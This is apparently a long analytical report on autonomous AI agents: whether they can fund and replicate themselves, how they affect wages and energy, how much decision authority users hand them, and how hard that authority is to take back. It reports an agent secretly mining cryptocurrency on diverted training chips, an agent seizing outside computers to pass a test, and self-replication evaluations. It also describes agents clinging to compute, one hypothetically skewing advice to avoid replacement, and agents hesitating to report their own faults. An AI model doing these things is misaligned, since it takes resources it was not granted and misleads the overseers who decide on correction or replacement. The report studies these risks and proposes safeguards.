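Most of these mistakes happened because the agents lacked information about the shop or kitchen, which staff or better records could help provide. The lack of customers is a more serious problem. Andon Labs is nevertheless offering its system to other businesses, and in November 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform for AI-run businesses, as Yu Hyeong-dong (2026) reported for the Korean news site AI Post. If shop owners sign up, their shops will provide much more evidence than a few publicity-friendly experiments can. A shop owner who uses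 Pion would presumably keep the profits, so a successful shop would not make its agent independent.

### Can agents copy themselves?

A self-funding agent with only one server is still easy to stop. Qu and colleagues therefore describe four levels of independence. At the first level, a person pays for the agent. At the second, the agent pays for itself but depends on one host. At the third, it can survive the loss of a host by setting up copies elsewhere. At the fourth, it can also change its methods when platforms try to stop it.

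*RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), an evaluation from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested five models on separate parts of the process by which an AI agent could copy itself: getting resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up on new machines and staying there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task. Models could rent servers and obtain weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but that they were improving quickly.

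Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that lost money selling tungsten cubes, so these results are probably well out of date. However, an agent that can do each part separately may still fail to do them all in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of four stages has only a 66% chance of completing all four.

Many agents could skip the hardest stage of replication, which is copying the model they run on. According to a comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the kind of agent the post describes can buy access to the same model from a new server and download most of its software from the internet, so it only has to move a handful of files. This makes copies easy to make, but every copy depends on the company that sells access to the model.

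Automaton already has the software to make copies, so agents seem to have the tools for the third level before most of them have reached the second. Copying is not much use to an agent that can't pay for even one server.

Even profitable agents would not necessarily multiply. Qu and colleagues point out that a family of copies lasts only if new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. In the illustration, a profitable agent has to run for 40 days before it can pay for a copy. If half of the agents lost their servers within that time and could not recover, the survivors' copies would only replace the losses. Hosts could stop the growth by finding and removing about 1.7% of these agents a day.

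### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent that takes compute without paying for it does not need customers. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report, describes such a case. Its team was training ROME, a model for agents, on Alibaba's cloud. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. One morning, the cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers.

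The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times in different training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its own records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent, without being prompted to, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital coins.

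ROME's technical report describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and does not say that the agent was raising money to keep itself running. The report also states that the tasks did not require these actions, so it is unclear what they were instrumental to. It does not say how much the agent mined, who received the coins or whether the agent ever tried to spend them. A news story that says ROME wanted to survive or get rich therefore adds a motive that its developers did not report.

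The incident still matters because work that doesn't earn enough to pay for compute can be profitable for an agent that diverts somebody else's. Suppose mining on some chips brings in $5 a day and renting them costs $20. An agent that pays the rent loses $15 a day by mining, but an agent that diverts the chips gains $5. Their owner bears the cost and may not notice. The ROME team might not have noticed without the firewall.

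Agents can also take compute for reasons other than survival. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over outside computers to score well on a test.

### What still limits an independent agent

Even an agent with good products has trouble selling them, because most of the internet is designed for people. Masumori and colleagues mention phone verification, tests meant to keep out bots, and unreliable logins. They had to create accounts for their agents and repair failures. samiopenlife reports that one publishing platform banned its account and another suspended it, both without explanation. In AI Digest's experiment, agents couldn't post on GitHub because they lacked logins, and one agent wasted a day on YouTube's publishing tools.

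Cryptocurrency removes some of these barriers, since anyone who holds the key to a wallet can use it without proving who they are. Qu and colleagues list several services that sell access to models or servers for cryptocurrency. But an agent also needs customers, and many customers use platforms that require an account held by a human. A human owner can open such an account for an agent, but can usually also close it.

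An agent that rents a strong model can also lose access if the provider notices suspicious activity or changes its rules. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own server, as one of the OpenLife agents did on a local machine. But larger models need more expensive hardware, and an agent running a small model may not earn enough to pay for it.

Finally, whoever owns the servers can switch them off. In SURVAIVAL, agents were especially reluctant to give up access or compute, but that makes little difference if the host doesn't need their cooperation. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make independent agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent could spread across providers and countries. That is probably right for a few well-funded agents, but an agent that spends all of the $20 it earns each day can't afford a second server.

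Qu and colleagues suggest that governments and companies watch for unusual patterns of automated server purchases. Cloud companies would have to do much of this monitoring, but they may be reluctant because they earn money from agents that pay for servers, and one provider, Conway Cloud, sells almost entirely to agents.

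## Would AI agents outbid people for work, energy and compute?

An agent that makes $6.74 in 41 days won't drive up the price of servers, but a large population of productive agents could, whether the agents or companies paid for the servers. They could also hold down people's wages while raising their living costs through higher electricity and land prices.

### Two populations in one economy

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines in the same way. Both absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves, and both supply labour. People eat food and machines use electricity, but in the model this makes no difference. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, writes the growth of each population as

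*N*′ = *G*(·) × *N*

Here *N* is the population now and *N*′ is the population one period later. The growth factor *G* depends on how much each member absorbs. It is 1 if they absorb just enough for their upkeep, and higher if they absorb more. Total output is

*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

*L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the labour of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities, and *T* is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Whatever people do not use goes to the machines.

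*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) mentions Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems will protect themselves and gather resources, but its model does not require machines to have goals of their own. The same equations apply to a server farm that grows because investors keep paying for it.

Korinek's frontier is the set of efficient combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain. In his simplest example, human and machine labour are interchangeable. Suppose, for illustration, that output is ten times the square root of the total number of workers, human and machine. Each new worker adds less output than the last because they all share the same land. A person needs 1 unit of output to live, and a machine that does the same work needs 0.2.

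Without machines, this economy supports 100 people, and one more worker would add only about 0.5 units. A machine that adds 0.5 and absorbs 0.2 leaves 0.3 for people, so people gain from having it. If it absorbed 0.8, it would use up more than it added and crowd people out. In general, people gain from the first machine if

(1 − α) × *A*ₘ/*s*ₘ > *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ

where *s* is the upkeep of one human or machine and α is the share of income that goes to owners of the land, which is half in this illustration.

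Once machines are productive enough to help, the outcome depends on who owns the land:

| | People | Machines | Total output | Earnings of one worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are no machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| People own all the land | 156 | 469 | 250 | 0.2 |
| People get 44% of the income from land | 100 | 1,500 | 400 | 0.125 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.1 |

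Output is highest when no people are left. Korinek argues that, contrary to a common belief, an economy does not need human customers, because machines can produce for other machines. In the second row, the owners stop at 469 machines because one more would not earn enough to cover its upkeep. In the third and fourth rows, machines spend their income from land on more machines.

The second row is the best outcome for people as a group, but it would be terrible for anyone without land. A person's work there earns 0.2 units, a fifth of what they need to live, and the rest has to come from rent. Korinek's frontier treats people as a single group, so it doesn't show this problem.

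Korinek also concludes that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population shrink towards zero unless people keep ownership of everything of value, machines have no use for the resources that people's goods require, or machines need some kind of human work.

The population figures are better read as the number of people the economy could support than as actual populations, because people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could feed.

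Machines could gain resources lawfully, by being more productive than people or by saving more patiently. They could also take resources outside the market. Korinek's example is the computer virus, which runs on other people's machines without paying. ROME did something similar when it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' chips.

### The comparative-advantage reply

Some economists are more optimistic about work. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything.

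He imagines an AI whose compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. If the AI sees the patient, the economy gains $1,000 but gives up $2,000 of engineering. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the economy gains $2,200. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in medicine, and it makes sense to leave the appointment to them even though the AI is five times better at it.

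This argument works only if there isn't enough compute to do both jobs. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he clarified that he had claimed good jobs were possible, not certain, and that they depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit but a shortage of energy is not, as in Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade.

Horses show what can go wrong. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, the horses' owners had better uses for the land and labor.

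Comparative advantage also says little about how much a job pays. If an hour of AI work costs $0.50 and can replace an hour of human work, a buyer who only cares about the result will not pay a person more than $0.50. If scarce compute raises the price of the AI hour to $20, a person can earn up to $20. But it matters a great deal why the price went up. The daily costs in this table are made up:

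| | Price of an AI hour | Most a person can earn in eight hours | Cost of living for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is plentiful | $0.50 | $4 | $40 |
| Chips are scarce | $20 | $160 | $40 |
| Energy and land are scarce | $20 | $160 | $200 |

A person can live on their wages only in the second case. In the third, they earn just as much, but data centres have driven up the price of heating, housing and food. Smith acknowledges this danger and supports laws to stop AI from using too much of the energy and land that people need. He thinks mass starvation is unlikely because most governments would step in.

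### How scarce land changes the result

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, regards the shortage of land and energy as the main long-run threat to wages. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can replace people in all kinds of work. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduces the number of workers until wages recover. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of running the AI, even if that is below subsistence.

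Barnett uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land. If their shares of income are 60%, 30% and 10%, and AI multiplies the number of workers by 1,000 while capital such as factories and roads stays the same, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and a doubling of productivity would make up for this.

The price of land is a bigger problem. In the same example, rents rise about 500-fold while wages halve, so a worker who could once rent a hectare can now rent only ten square metres. General productivity growth doesn't help, because it raises rents as much as wages. Better farming could help if it let people live on much less land.

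Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. He is more hopeful about the near future, when AI may speed up innovation enough to raise wages. He stresses that these guesses are about wages and not welfare, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

### When wages survive

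Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about total wages. In his model, AI can do all work if it has enough compute, and compute keeps growing. Each worker's pay then settles at or below the value of the compute needed to do their work, but total wages never fall below their pre-AI level.

His argument for this is that if some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they did before, they would earn their old wages there. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add the most, so they must be worth at least as much outside the zone.

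Workers could be better off than before and still receive only a tiny share of total income, with most of the rest going to the owners of compute. Barnett makes a similar distinction between absolute and relative wealth.

However, the zone needs land and power. If AI companies have bid up the price of land, people in the zone have to pay that price too, and the argument fails. Restrepo acknowledges this, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that income from wages and land together would still rise, though people who own no land might not share in the gain.

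Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, so his result does not show that workers would gain relative to today. They doubt that compute will keep growing so fast, because chip improvements have slowed. Slower growth could delay the replacement of workers for a long time.

Restrepo and Smith also disagree about how high wages could go. Smith expects the value of scarce compute to keep rising as society gets richer, and human pay to rise with it. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute falls to a fixed level, so wages stop growing. They grow again only if AI also does research that makes everyone more productive.

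*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes workers into tasks machines can't yet do, which lowers wages. Investment gives the economy more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people invest.

If there is an endless supply of harder tasks, the result depends on the speed of automation. The formulas in the paper, with the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, give roughly these results:

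| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 13.5% | 9% |
| more than 18% | none, after a collapse |

The higher growth rates are far outside historical experience, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers. Workers gain from automation up to a point, then gain less, and then lose. In a simulation where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three.

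Adding a fixed resource makes the outlook worse. If it accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow 1% pace of automation. After 25 years, human labour is no longer scarce and earns only as much as machines do. Korinek and Suh therefore agree with Barnett that scarce resources can ruin an otherwise good outcome for workers, though automated research could counteract this for a while.

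These models mostly leave out how people work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) study an example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others cooperate. Before AI arrives, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each. Running one copy of an AI costs 1. When the AI is about as capable as the average person, everyone keeps their job because teams of people with different skills still outperform it, but the coders' and writers' pay falls to 2.90 each.

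If the AI becomes better than anyone at coding and writing but not at coordinating, coders' and writers' pay falls to 0.39, while coordinators earn slightly more, at 0.48. If the AI is also superhuman at coordinating, coders and writers still have work in a small market, but coordinators do not.

This result is not very reassuring, because jobs survive partly through people accepting a very large pay cut. Imas and colleagues assume here that people will work for as little as 0.25. When they raise this minimum to 1, further improvements in AI eventually leave all twelve coders and writers without work.

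### Which people gain and which lose

AI would probably not affect all workers' pay in the same way. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff, from those who build AI and those who only use it, such as doctors. As AI improves, the pay of replaceable workers falls along with the price of AI. The pay of AI builders grows faster than the economy, while doctors' pay keeps up with the economy.

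Jackson and Kanik's equations imply that if making AI depends equally on builders and replaceable workers, each doubling of AI productivity quadruples builders' pay relative to that of replaceable workers. This holds however many workers of each kind there are.

This result also applies only while AI is still replacing people and people are still needed to build it. AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so the people who build it may eventually become replaceable too.

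### Korinek's remedies

Korinek proposes three policies. Governments could give everyone enough income to stay alive at current prices, reserve some resources for people, or steer technology in a direction that suits people better.

In the illustration with land, if the population stays at 100 and people own all the land, the economy has 525 machines and produces 250 units. Each person earns 0.2 from work and needs another 0.8 to subsist, or 80 units in total. Income from land is 125 units, so a 64% tax on it would bring everyone up to a subsistence income even if a few people owned all the land.

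A fixed payment may not be enough if prices rise. An income of $40 a day covers living costs of $40 a day, but not $200. The government would have to raise the payment as AI pushed up the price of energy and food. Reserving farmland and electricity for people protects them more directly, but lowers total output. Smith's proposed limits on data centres are a version of this.

Steering technology could mean investing in ways to grow food on less land, or in AI that helps workers without replacing them. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can keep wages growing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Reserving certain jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, can also support wages if there are enough of these jobs.

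Jackson and Kanik would tax the workers who gain from AI. If the aim is only to keep the workers AI can replace as well off as they were before it, the tax rate rises at first and can later fall, because the winners' pay grows so much that a small share of it is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. All of these policies depend on governments still having a reason to look after people who have lost their economic leverage.

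### What the job figures show so far

AI agents have become better at paid work very quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agents' success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. By Anthropic's figures, it reached 41.3% in November.

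A success rate of 41% can lead clients to try an AI before hiring a person, but it does not mean that 41% of freelancers will lose their work. The average project is worth $600. Suppose an AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs $100, and a person has to redo every failure for $600. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first costs $705 on average, so the client hires a person from the start. At 41.3%, it costs about $472. Under these assumptions, trying the AI first saves money once the success rate exceeds 20%, a level the best agents passed between July and November.

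Employment data lag behind such changes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to study jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations did much better. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark.

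These findings may be compatible, since companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone or cutting pay. But both studies cover a period when AI agents were far weaker than they are now. In October 2026, Imas and colleagues still saw no big effects on overall employment, though they mentioned leaner start-ups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

The share of American income that goes to workers has fallen to a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Restrepo's model would predict this, but the fall is weak evidence that AI is responsible. Korinek listed a falling labour share as a possible sign of the rise of intelligent machines in January 2018, years before companies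 could buy agents that do office work. Economists have many other explanations for the decline, including globalisation and the growing market power of large companies.

To attribute the latest fall to AI, researchers would need to show that it is concentrated in companies and occupations that adopted AI, and larger there than the earlier trend would predict. They would need the same evidence for the decline in young programmers' jobs, since higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

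### Chips and electricity

Demand for electricity is easier to attribute. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, which projects 1,000 by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The 2030 total would be around 3% of the world's electricity, leaving nearly all of it for other uses.

Local shortages are more plausible. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can supply. A family in Virginia can't easily use spare electricity from another continent, so its bills may rise even if the world as a whole has plenty.

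For workers, the type of shortage matters as much as its size. The agency says that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid, are holding back growth. Most of these shortages limit AI much more than they limit people, so the world currently looks more like the second row of the table on wages and living costs than the third. Smith's argument works best in the situation described in the second row.

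Compute may not remain the main limit, because companies can build more chip factories. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns for a while and then become ordinary capital. If land and energy then become the main limits, growth in AI, which now leaves room for human workers, could start to price them out.

### Who is bidding

Nearly all demand for compute comes from companies. Technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, according to the Darden School of Business. Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, though that includes other things, such as warehouses. The few hundred dollars that independent agents have earned are negligible by comparison.

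Korinek regards large technology companies as the closest existing thing to his intelligent machines. They absorb ever more resources to maintain and improve themselves, and their shareholders have limited control. He calculates that in 2018 people's consumption was 68% of American GDP, machines absorbed 18% and government spending was 17%. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) But he counts all investment as absorption by machines, including investment in houses and in servers that exist because people pay for what runs on them.

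When a household is outbid for electricity, what the winner does with its profits matters more than whether it is a company or an agent. A company pays wages, taxes and dividends, which people can spend on food and heating. An agent that kept its own earnings could spend all of them on compute. In Korinek's model, this spending takes the economy from 469 machines to 1,500.

A survival drive could also make an agent bid more than a company would. Suppose a server costs $20 a day and the agent running on it earns $15. A company would normally switch the agent off. An agent that wanted to keep running would cover the $5 daily loss from its savings for as long as it could, but $200 would last only 40 days. It could keep outbidding people only if it was also good at making money or owned something valuable.

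The rules for such a market are still unclear, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the institutions that AI agents would need as an open question for economists. A natural start would be to require every agent to have a human owner, who could take the profits and be taxed on them. But a company whose owners let its AI reinvest every dollar in more compute would bid for electricity much like an agent that owned itself.

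## How much decision authority is passing to AI agents, and can people take it back?

An owner who lets an AI reinvest every dollar gives up decisions as well as money. Most users of AI agents give up much less, but it may still be more than they realise. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip also leaves it to decide whether a shorter layover is worth $80. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions give an agent considerable authority over how it does a task.

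### Four degrees of delegation

When AI has the least authority, it advises and a person decides. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about their finances, according to Quartz (2026). British members of Parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues, but they can still discard the drafts.

Users give up more decision authority when an AI agent acts unless they object than when it needs their approval first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. If the user switches on auto-approve, it keeps working without approval, and the user has to interrupt to stop it.

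AI agents can also make decisions that people learn about only afterwards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for business agents, a change in a customer database can trigger an agent that acts in the background without approval. Staff may find out from the records, but they can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

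At the highest degree of authority, AI controls which decisions reach people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent business messages. If such an agent wrongly treats a complaint as unimportant, the manager never learns that there was anything to decide. Claude, which rated agents' actions for the study, gave these alerts an average risk of only 1.7 out of 10. That seems right for the alerts an agent sends, but its worst mistake would probably be failing to send one.

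Approval can also become a formality. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an approval rate of 93%. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It would be more useful to know how often they approve harmful requests.

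### How much authority users hand over

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

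That is plausible for software, because a user can run the code and see whether it works. It may not hold for legal or medical work, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. In 32% of interruptions users were supplying missing information or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow or doing too much, so many interruptions were not attempts to overrule the agent.

Anthropic's own staff went through a similar change. Between August and December 2025, they went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they seem to have had good reason to supervise it less. Much delegation probably happens this way, without anyone deciding to give up control.

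People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are a useful safeguard, but they also mean the agent largely chooses which decisions reach the user.

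About 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they didn't. The data end in early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since.

Users of some other agents have fewer ways to step in. Staufer and colleagues examined public information on 30 leading agents available at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four had none documented even though they worked autonomously. Those four may still have a stop control, but staff who don't know about it can't use it. Users could not easily steer five of the 30 during a task. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a company might hesitate to do if only one agent was causing problems.

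People also hand over personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found at least moderate potential for disempowerment in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Most such conversations do no visible harm. The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 5,600. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate may be higher, because people who regret a message don't always tell the AI.

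### Agents that spend money

When OpenAI introduced purchases in ChatGPT in September 2025, users had to agree to each step (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the company's personal agents, called Dots, pay for things. Users still approve every purchase, for example with a face scan. But OpenAI expects users eventually to let the agents buy things without approval, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which coding agents might also buy compute.

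These agents are spreading quickly. In December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). So far, people mostly use AI to choose what to buy rather than to place orders. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used it this way in 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). The share of orders placed by agents understates AI's influence, because a shopper who always buys the first suggestion has effectively handed over the choice.

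Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract that can't cover every case. A spending limit of $200 a month caps the loss but doesn't determine which shop gets the money. Independent mistakes by agents would largely cancel out across millions of shoppers, but if the agents all favoured the same marketplace, prices could stop reflecting what people want. That risk is greater when a few agent products dominate. Meta's Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, cited in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

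Some companies refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and that Schwab and JPMorgan block them too. Withholding authority from agents at this stage is much easier than taking it back once a business relies on them.

### Why authority is hard to take back

Suppose a company lets an agent handle refunds. The staff who used to do the work leave or get out of practice. The agent handles far more cases than people could check, competitors adopt agents of their own, and the company connects its accounts and warehouse to the agent's records. Each of these steps has happened somewhere, and each makes it harder for people to take refund decisions back.

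People who rely on AI can lose skills and become worse at a job than they were before they had it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they later performed without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the drop. If the AI was the cause, a clinic that stopped using it would miss growths in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before it introduced the system. Some lost skills matter less. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use GPS lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

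Decisions can also come too fast for people to review. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple program, not an AI agent. From 2016, it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with an average calculated from their annual tax records, and demanded an explanation for any difference. Many people who couldn't disprove a debt had to pay it. Officials had previously started about 20,000 such reviews a year, and the program started about 20,000 a week. If an official can check 35 cases a week, checking them all would take nearly 600 officials. People took back the decision after about three years, when the government abandoned the method in late 2019 in the face of a court challenge. The government later promised refunds on 470,000 debts.

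Competition is another obstacle to taking authority back from AI agents. OpenAI launched its Dots personal agents to compete with Meta's Muse less than a day after delaying another model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Retailers face similar pressure. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopping agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. Those brands may have been growing faster anyway, but a manager who sees this figure is unlikely to switch the agent off.

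Rivals sometimes keep delegating because they all benefit. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence from German petrol stations, where such algorithms came into use in 2017. If the stations all earn more with the algorithms, none has a reason to stop using them, even though drivers pay more.

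Finally, other systems may come to depend on the one people want to remove. Britain's Post Office ran its branches on an accounting program called Horizon, whose faulty figures contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of branch managers. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that early versions had been unreliable. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, partly because its attempt to replace the program had run late and over budget. Every branch needed Horizon to serve customers, which was enough to keep it in use even though it did nothing to protect itself.

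AI agents could create a similar dependence across many companies at once, since nearly all the agents Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that replaces one agent with another may still be relying on the same model.

### What self-preservation would add

An agent that advises on its own renewal, budget or replacement has a conflict of interest if it is disposed to keep itself running. It could influence the decision without lying outright. Suppose switching to another system would save a company $30,000 if it goes well and cost $200,000 if it fails. At a 10% chance of failure, the company can expect to gain 0.9 × $30,000 − 0.1 × $200,000 = $7,000, so it should switch. If the agent instead puts the chance at 15%, which would be hard to prove wrong, the company can expect to lose $4,500, so it keeps the agent.

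The danger is greatest when the agent also decides what people see. An agent that sorts a manager's email could leave out an offer from a competing supplier or treat complaints about itself as routine. The manager would then have no reason to consider replacing it.

An agent can have a conflict of interest even without a survival drive, because its maker may profit from its choices. In 2025, The Decoder expected OpenAI to take a cut of purchases made through ChatGPT, although Constantin reports that OpenAI takes none from Wallet for now. Regulators can ban commissions, as Britain has done since 2013 for advice on most retail investments. A bias that came from an agent's training would be harder to regulate, because there would be no payment to ban.

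### Which rules for human advisers would carry over

Several existing rules assume that an adviser with something to gain may give bad advice without meaning to. These rules are useful for AI because people can apply them without settling whether the agent really wants to survive.

| Rule for people | Equivalent for an AI agent | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal officials must stay out of decisions that affect their own finances | The agent gives no advice on its own renewal, budget or replacement | Yes, if somebody else knows enough to decide |
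| British company directors must declare an interest in a proposed deal | The agent states that the decision affects it | Only partly, because a warning doesn't remove the bias |
| The lead auditor of a US public company must step aside after five years | The company regularly hands the work to people or another system | Yes, but it costs money |
| Doctors must act in their patients' interests | The developer trains the agent to put its user first | Only as well as the training works |

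Keeping the agent out of the decision is the most promising of these rules, because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But the agent may have the only information about how well it has been doing. A company could let it supply records while a person chooses the questions and compares the alternatives. The company would also need records from other sources, such as complaints sent directly to staff, especially since agents in tests have been reluctant to report their own faults.

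Disclosing a conflict of interest could backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. An AI agent may not exaggerate more when it has to disclose, but people reading its advice would probably still discount it too little.

A second AI's opinion is easy to get, but it may not be independent. If both agents run on the same model, they may share a bias, and a model that identifies with its weights might favour keeping either agent. A system from another developer would be better, although it too could gain from the decision if its maker hoped to win the contract.

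Regular handovers, in which people do the agent's work for one week every few months, also help people keep their skills and show the company what switching away from the agent would cost. This would make it harder for an agent to exaggerate the risk of replacing it.

Of the safeguards used with human advisers, penalties are the hardest to apply to AI agents. A human adviser who hides a conflict of interest can lose a licence or a job, but if an AI agent does this, courts would have to penalise the company that supplied or used it. A supplier that was liable for biased advice about renewal would have a reason to test for it, but the customer would first have to discover the bias.

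## Would displacement be gradual or abrupt?

A company that learns its agent has given biased advice can correct the mistake if it still has the time and staff, so it matters whether people lose work and authority slowly or suddenly. "Gradual" and "abrupt" can refer to three things: how many years displacement takes, whether people lose control all at once, and whether they could still reverse the displacement.

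### Three questions with different answers

A sudden change can be easier to reverse than a gradual one. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and announced that they were in charge, but people reversed the coup within three days. A minority language can take a century to die out, with no decisive day, as each generation of parents speaks it a little less to their children, and reviving it afterwards is extremely hard.

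Displacement can also be fast without any single abrupt event. If ten thousand companies each let AI agents take over their purchasing within two years, a lot of authority would move from people to agents, even though no agent had seized it.

The literature describes three main paths:

| Path | How long it might take | Break in control | When people could no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual throughout | Years or decades | None | At some point that they may not notice |
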